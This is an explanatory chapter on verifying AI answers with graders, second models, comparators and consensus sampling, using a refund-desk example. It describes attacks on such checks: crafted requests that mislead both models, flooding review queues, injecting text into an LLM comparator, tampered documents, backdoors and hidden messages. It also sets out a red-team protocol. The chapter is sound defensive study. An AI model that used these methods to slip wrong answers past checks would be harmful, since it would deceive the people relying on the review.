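Suppose the grader marks 11% of 10,000 answers as wrong. Among 500 answers that people check, it marks 60 as wrong, but only 40 of these are, and it misses another 5 errors. It therefore marks 12% of this sample as wrong when the true figure is 9%. Subtracting this 3-point difference from 11% gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

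The margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 500 checked answers alone. Without the grader, people would have to check about 760 answers to get the same precision. This modest saving depends on how accurate the grader is. If the grader is poor enough, this simple formula can give a less precise estimate than the checked sample alone. Later versions avoid this by giving the automatic grades less weight.

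The correction works even if the grader shares the models' mistakes. If the grader also counts the purchase day as day one, it will mark those wrong dates as right, but people will find such errors in the sample they check, and the correction will include them. This works only if the sample is random. If people check only the answers on which the two models disagree, the correction will leave out the errors the models share.

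### When people disagree with the models and with each other

All these corrections assume that a person's answer is correct, which is easier to defend for a fact, such as a refund date, than for a judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked models why school students had made mistakes in online mathematics lessons. The possible reasons included a conceptual gap, a procedural slip (carrying out the right method wrongly) and choosing the wrong operation. Another label was for transcripts that didn't contain enough information to tell.

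Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic labelled 100 transcript segments. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the final human labels. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.568 against the human labels, within the same range as the individual models.

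The models tended to make the same mistake of diagnosing a conceptual gap too often. They gave this label to 61% of the procedural slips and to 35% of the segments that people had considered impossible to diagnose. In one recording, the student correctly stated two steps of a division before the sound became unclear. The human raters declined to diagnose it, but all three models reported a conceptual gap. A tutor who trusted their agreement might reteach something the student already understood.

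The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussing their answers, the two raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 segments, and their kappa was only 0.588, about the same as the kappa between the models and the final labels. If each segment has one correct label, the inequality for disagreements implies that the raters' error rates added up to at least 29%, so at least one rater had an error rate of at least 14.5%.

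The raters resolved these disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. This probably removed some errors, but it couldn't reveal any that both raters had made. The sample also contained extra cases of the kinds hardest to tell apart, and only six procedural slips, so the 61% is a rough figure. The study can't show exactly how often the models were wrong, but it gives good reason not to treat their agreement as proof of a correct diagnosis.

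Human labels are especially suspect when trained people often disagree, when the record lacks information they would need, or when the categories overlap. It then helps to have two people label each case independently, to keep their original answers, and to allow "can't tell" as a label. For some questions, such as forecasts, a later event gives a better standard than anyone's opinion.

Auditors can make mistakes even on simple questions. If the clerk who audits 400 agreed refund dates miscalculates 1% of them, about 4 of the 8 apparent errors may be the clerk's own. Rechecking those 8 cases takes little time. A second clerk should also recalculate some of the dates the first clerk confirmed, in case the first clerk made the same mistake as the models.

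## Testing the check against an attacker

All the error rates so far come from requests that nobody had designed to mislead the models, so they are weak evidence of how the check would handle a customer who wants a refund she is no longer entitled to. If her last day to claim was 2 March and today is 7 March, she needs the desk to use a later deadline. She can choose the wording of her request, attach documents, and try again if the first attempt fails.

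A check can have very good average results and still fail against an attacker. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the panel of four models gave unanimous answers to 93.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and 98.5% of those answers were right. A typical request is therefore unlikely to cause a shared error, but an attacker can search for one that does. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes both models give the same wrong date. An honest customer will almost never use such a wording, but someone who tries a thousand wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it.

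### What an attacker may want

An attack does the most damage when both models give the same wrong answer, because the desk then acts on it without a review. To cause this, the attacker has to control which error the models make. If her request leads the first model to answer 9 March and the second 16 March, the comparator reports a disagreement and a person looks at the case.

Forcing a disagreement is easier, since it takes only one changed answer. Suppose the desk gets 1,000 requests a day, escalates the usual 140, and has enough staff for 200 reviews. An attacker who adds 100 requests that nearly always cause a disagreement raises the load to about 240, and the queue grows by 40 cases a day. Honest customers wait longer, which may be all the attacker wants. Flooding the queue can also get wrong answers through if the desk's software accepts the first model's answer whenever the queue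 is full, or if tired reviewers begin to approve cases without reading them. When the queue is full, the software should hold escalated answers until someone has reviewed them.

If the comparator is a language model, the attacker can try to influence it too. It reads both answers, and the first model's answer may repeat part of the customer's message. If that text influences the comparator, the check can pass a wrong date even though the second model gave the right one. Screening the text for hidden instructions only partly helps, since the detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* missed many attacks at a low false-alarm rate. A program that extracts one date from each answer and checks that they match is much safer, because it ignores everything else the models write.

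### Material that both models read

Both models usually receive the same documents as well as the same request. Suppose the customer attaches a copy of the terms in which she has changed "30 days" to "37 days". Both models count correctly from 31 January and answer 9 March, and ten more models would give the same date. Two models that search the web and find the same false page have the same problem.

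Comparing the two models' answers can't solve this, so the desk should take the terms and the purchase date from its own records and use the customer's message only to find the order. If it must rely on outside material, it can give the two models documents from different sources, so that an attacker has to tamper with both.

### Attacks that fail on the second model

An attack *transfers* if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker designed it for. A second model could help catch many attacks because they may not transfer, or may transfer but produce a different error.

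Suppose an attack gets the first model to give the attacker's date in 40% of attempts, and the second model gives the same date in 30% of those cases. The attacker's date then passes the check in 12% of attempts (0.4 × 0.3), compared with 40% if the desk used the first model alone. In another 28% of attempts, the first model gives the attacker's date but the second doesn't, so the desk escalates the request.

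A 12% success rate is still high if the attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time. If the desk stops handling a customer's requests automatically after the first alarm, she gets her date accepted before then in at most 12 / (12 + 28), or 30%, of cases, however often she tries. That limit no longer holds if she can easily open new accounts.

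Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, measured how much combining several models helps against attacks on images. They trained three image classifiers on the same photographs of traffic signs and combined their outputs in several ways. They then altered the test images with two standard attacks. FGSM makes one small change in the direction that most increases a model's error, while PGD takes many smaller steps (ten in this study) and is much stronger. The table shows the percentage of signs recognised correctly at the larger of the two limits they set on the size of the change.

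| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3 | 92.2 | 41.6 |
| VGG16 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 51.3 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 51.1 |
| Majority vote | 97.9 | 97.6 | 61.7 |
| Weighted vote on probabilities | 98.4 | 98.1 | 62.2 |

(The weighted vote adds up the models' probabilities for each sign and gives more weight to models that make fewer dangerous errors.)

Under the stronger attack, the weighted vote did 10.9 percentage points better than VGG16, the best single model. Gao and colleagues chose to compare it with AlexNet, the weakest of the three models, which gave a gain of 20.6 points. On a second set of signs, called ArTS, the weighted vote beat the best single model by only 0.6 points, and the plain majority vote did worse than that model.

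How the system combined the outputs also mattered. On the first set, the weighted vote made 48 errors of the most dangerous kind, such as confusing two very different speed limits, while EfficientNetB0 alone made 169 and the majority vote made 324. The majority vote may have done worse partly because the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three models disagreed, whereas a two-model check would have escalated those cases.

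So using several models can weaken an attack. However, the study describes no attack designed to defeat the combined vote, and even without such an attack the system got more than a third of the signs wrong on the first set. The study also doesn't report how often two models gave the same wrong sign, which we would need to know to judge a two-model check.

### Attacks designed for both models

The 30% in the example came from attacks designed for the first model. An attacker who knows about the second can look for requests that mislead both, so more than 12% of her attempts may get through. For example, if an attack works on the first model 35% of the time and the second model repeats the error in 80% of those cases, 28% of attempts get through.

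Her success rate still can't exceed that of the best attack on either model alone. If no attack misleads the first model more than 40% of the time, none can mislead both models more often than that. In this example, a well-informed attacker could therefore succeed between 12% and 40% of the time, and a test that uses only attacks on the first model gives the 12% figure.

Researchers have studied this problem in depth for image classification. An *adversarial example* is an input that is close to an ordinary one but that a model misclassifies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten methods of detecting such inputs, many of which failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues studied combinations of defences and concluded, in the title of their paper, that ensembles of weak defences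 are not strong.

A test against old attacks can easily miss this weakness, because it shows only that the defence stops those attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack to defeat it, which is called an *adaptive attack*.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

A two-model check relies on manipulated inputs being much easier to notice than to answer correctly, since it only has to escalate the request. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that this advantage is smaller than it seems.

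Suppose a detector gives the right label for an original image. An attacker may change the image by up to 10 units, on some measure of distance, and for every such change the detector either gives the right label or rejects the image. From this detector one can construct a classifier that never rejects anything and is always right for changes of up to 5 units:

1. Run the detector on the altered image, which is at most 5 units from the original. If the detector gives a label, use it. The label must be right, because the image is within 10 units of the original.
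2. If the detector rejects the image, search every image within 5 units of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.
3. The search always finds something, because the original image is itself within 5 units.
4. Any label it finds must be right. An image within 5 units of the altered one is at most 5 + 5 = 10 units from the original, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance.

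So if a detector is reliable at one distance, a classifier exists that is reliable at half that distance. Nobody could use this classifier in practice, because the search would take far too long, but the result is useful for testing whether a claim about a detector is believable.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any researchers had built. One detector supposedly handled 75% of small photographs correctly for changes of up to 2.9 units. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45 units, where the best existing one achieved 30%. According to Tramèr, the main reason for these implausible results was that most of the detectors had never been tested against adaptive attacks. Stronger attacks later broke several of them.

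Published figures for systems with mathematically proven accuracy under attack fit the theorem well. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at a given distance, and a classifier had 39% at half that distance.

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The classifier needs an enormous amount of computation, and nobody has proved that so much computation couldn't produce a breakthrough. He considers this unlikely because the best methods at the time seemed to be limited more by data than by computing power. The theorem also allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can.

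A two-model check is a detector in Tramèr's sense, because it either answers or escalates. But his theorem applies to text only in part. It assumes that a small change to the input leaves the right answer the same, whereas changing one digit of a purchase date changes the refund deadline. An attacker who writes to a refund desk can also add whole paragraphs. So the theorem doesn't prove that two language models will fail, but it is a good reason to doubt a claim that comparing two vulnerable models reliably exposes attacks, unless someone has seriously tried to defeat the comparison.

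### Evidence on language models

Most of the evidence on whether attacks transfer between language models concerns *jailbreaks*, texts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) note in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that current models are often vulnerable to "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many models regardless of how their developers trained them. Choosing a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

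The refund attack may be much harder than a jailbreak. A jailbreak can succeed on two models that then write quite different texts, while the customer needs both models to give the same wrong date. That extra requirement disappears if the desk asks only whether she is entitled to a refund, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree. The desk should have both models return the date and use a program to check whether it has passed.

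A second model probably helps more against a *backdoor*, a fault someone plants in a model to make it misbehave when a request contains a particular trigger. To get the same wrong answer from both models, the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in each. That is much harder if two unconnected companies train the models, but not if one model is a modified version of the other.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

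Engineers of distributed computer systems have long dealt with components that may behave maliciously. They call such behaviour a *Byzantine fault*, and a system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly despite a limited number of these faults. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose applying the methods for tolerating these faults to groups of AI models.

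In the classical result, tolerating $f$ faulty components takes at least

$$N = 3f + 1$$

components, of which $2f + 1$ must agree on a decision. To tolerate one faulty model, the system needs four, and three of them must agree. Any two groups of three out of four have at least two members in common, and at most one of those is faulty. Two conflicting decisions would therefore need an honest model to support both, which it won't do.

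Two models can't tolerate any fault in this sense. They can reveal that something is wrong and stop, but they can't continue without help. For a refund desk with its own comparator, three models would be enough to outvote a single faulty one. The fourth is needed when the models have to agree among themselves, because a malicious model could then send different answers to the others.

Comparing the outputs is a weak point in the proposal. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that AI outputs may be hard to compare, and suggest reducing them to a common set of options, such as labels or high-level commands. That suits a car choosing between "brake" and "continue", or a desk that needs a date. They also suggest checking several AI assistants' answers to a complex question for consistency. This requires a comparator that can judge free text, and an attacker can try to influence that comparator.

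The guarantee also requires that no single flaw affects more than $f$ models. An attack that transfers between models can break this requirement. If it misleads three of the four models in the same way, they can outvote the one that is right. deVadoss and Artzt recommend varied designs and cite the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth ran independently written software. Their paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments, so it can't show how varied language models would have to be.

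### Comparing probabilities instead of texts

Two honest models almost never write the same long report, so requiring an exact match would escalate nearly everything. Comparing texts also can't reveal some kinds of manipulation. For example, a model may hide a secret message in its choice of words without making the text look unusual. Kalai and colleagues propose *consensus sampling*, a method that compares the probabilities the models give to an answer.

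With two models it works like this:

1. Choose one of the models at random and have it write an answer, $y$.
2. Calculate the probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ that the two models give to this exact answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability

$$\frac{\min\bigl(p_1(y),\,p_2(y)\bigr)}{\tfrac12\bigl(p_1(y)+p_2(y)\bigr)}$$

4. If the answer fails, start again with a new one. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

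An answer always passes if both models would give it with equal probability, and never passes if only one of them could give it. In the general version, there are $k$ models, and the user assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe but doesn't know which. An answer's chance of passing is then the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all $k$.

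The method guarantees that

$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

where a model's risk is its own probability of giving an unsafe answer to this request. The guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write one down in advance.

Suppose the attacker controls the second model, which now gives 9 March a probability of 0.90 and the correct date, 2 March, 0.10. The first model still gives 2 March 0.89, 1 March 0.10 and 9 March 0.01. Picking one of the two models at random and using its answer would give the attacker's date 45.5% of the time. Consensus sampling with one round returns 9 March 1% of the time and 2 March 10% of the time, and abstains the other 89%. With five rounds, it abstains only 56% of the time but returns 9 March 4% of the time, just under the guaranteed limit of 5 × 1% = 5%.

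For an answer as short as a date, the ordinary two-model check offers similar protection to consensus sampling. If each model answers once, both give 9 March with probability 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and both give 2 March with probability 8.9%. The product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller of them, so the simpler method gives the attacker no advantage. Consensus sampling is mainly useful for longer answers, where two texts rarely match but both models might plausibly have written either one.

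#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how the safe models respond to the attacker's actual request. If her wording leads both models to give 9 March with probability 0.9, both are unsafe on that request, and the method will usually return 9 March. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks.

With only two models, $s$ has to be 1, because setting it to 2 just returns the answer of a randomly chosen model. With $s = 1$, the limit on unsafe answers holds as long as one model is safe, but the other can force the system to abstain every time by giving only answers that the safe one would never give.

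Abstention is limited only if a majority of the models are safe and their likely answers overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, or about 35% after ten rounds.

The main practical difficulty is too little overlap. Two models may prefer different punctuation or phrasing, and over a long text these differences can make the overlap extremely small even if both models are harmless. Short, tightly specified answers overlap much more. Kalai and colleagues suggest guiding several models towards a common style but leave this largely to future work.

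The researchers tested consensus sampling on images, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and the share of trials in which it abstained fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source was not designed to imitate them. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

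The method also needs each model's probability for a complete answer, which many commercial services don't provide. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) reports this problem for a related rule that takes the smaller of two probabilities for each token. For one model, the service returned only twenty tokens at each position, after removing the unlikely ones. At some positions the two lists had no token in common, so the method had to abstain. The service also never returned the marker that ends a text.

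#### A dispute about abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. In simulations where a minority of the models were unsafe, it abstained 72% of the time. When the unsafe models worked together, it abstained 83% of the time, and only 1.5% of all runs returned an answer from a safe model. The paper proposes a version that never abstains, because after a set number of failed rounds it chooses among the best rejected answers. With this version, 83% of answers came from safe models in the first test, and 68% did when the unsafe models worked together.

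These figures make the original method look worse than it is, because they count every abstention as a failure. They also track which model wrote an answer, while the guarantee is about whether the answer is harmful. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would have given too. Still, when the unsafe models worked together, safe models wrote fewer than a tenth of the answers that consensus sampling returned. That result is worth testing with real models and real harms.

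Removing abstention would be a mistake for a refund desk, because a system that must always answer may give the attacker the date she wants. When the system abstains, the request goes to a person.

### A test protocol

To test its check, the desk needs people to try to defeat it, preferably people who didn't build it. They should work on a copy of the system, with real requests whose correct answers the desk knows. For each request, they choose a wrong answer in advance, such as a refund date a week too late. An attempt succeeds only if the desk would act on that answer without a review.

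The desk should repeat the test with different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Here are invented results for 200 requests, with up to 20 attempts on each:

| What the testers know | First model gives the chosen date | Desk acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| How to send a request | 30 (15%) | 6 (3%) |
| The first model and its prompt | 80 (40%) | 24 (12%) |
| Both models, both prompts and the comparator | 70 (35%) | 56 (28%) |

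The last row matters most, because a desk that ran only the first two tests would conclude that the second model stops most attacks. In the third test, the testers misled the first model less often but got more than twice as many wrong dates through the check. It is safest to assume that attackers will eventually learn which models the desk uses, since companies often announce this and former employees know it.

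If the comparator blocks one kind of attempt, the testers should study why and design another. After the desk fixes a weakness, it should rerun the old attacks to confirm the repair and try new ones aimed at the repaired system. Otherwise it repeats the mistake that Tramèr found in many published detectors.

Forced disagreement needs a separate test, because the testers are now trying to make the models disagree. The desk first runs the 200 requests without any attack. Suppose the models disagree on 28 of them, the usual 14%. The testers then attack the other 172 and cause a disagreement on 122, which gives a *forced-disagreement rate* of 71%. If the models still disagree on the original 28, the desk would escalate 150 of the 200 requests, or 75%. At one dollar per review, a thousand such requests would cost $750 instead of $140. The desk can then work out how many hostile requests would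 fill its review queue, and set a limit per customer well below that number.

The testers should also record how many attempts and hours each successful attack took, and what access to the models it required. An attack that takes a day and gains a €20 refund isn't worth repeating unless the same wording works for all other customers. The testers should therefore try each successful attack on requests they didn't design it for. An attack that works widely is far more serious than the effort behind it suggests, because one person can develop it and thousands can copy it.

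If the testers never succeed, the desk can't treat the result like a clean audit. An audit uses a random sample of the requests the desk receives, but the testers' failed attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. The next attacker may know something the testers didn't, or have more time.
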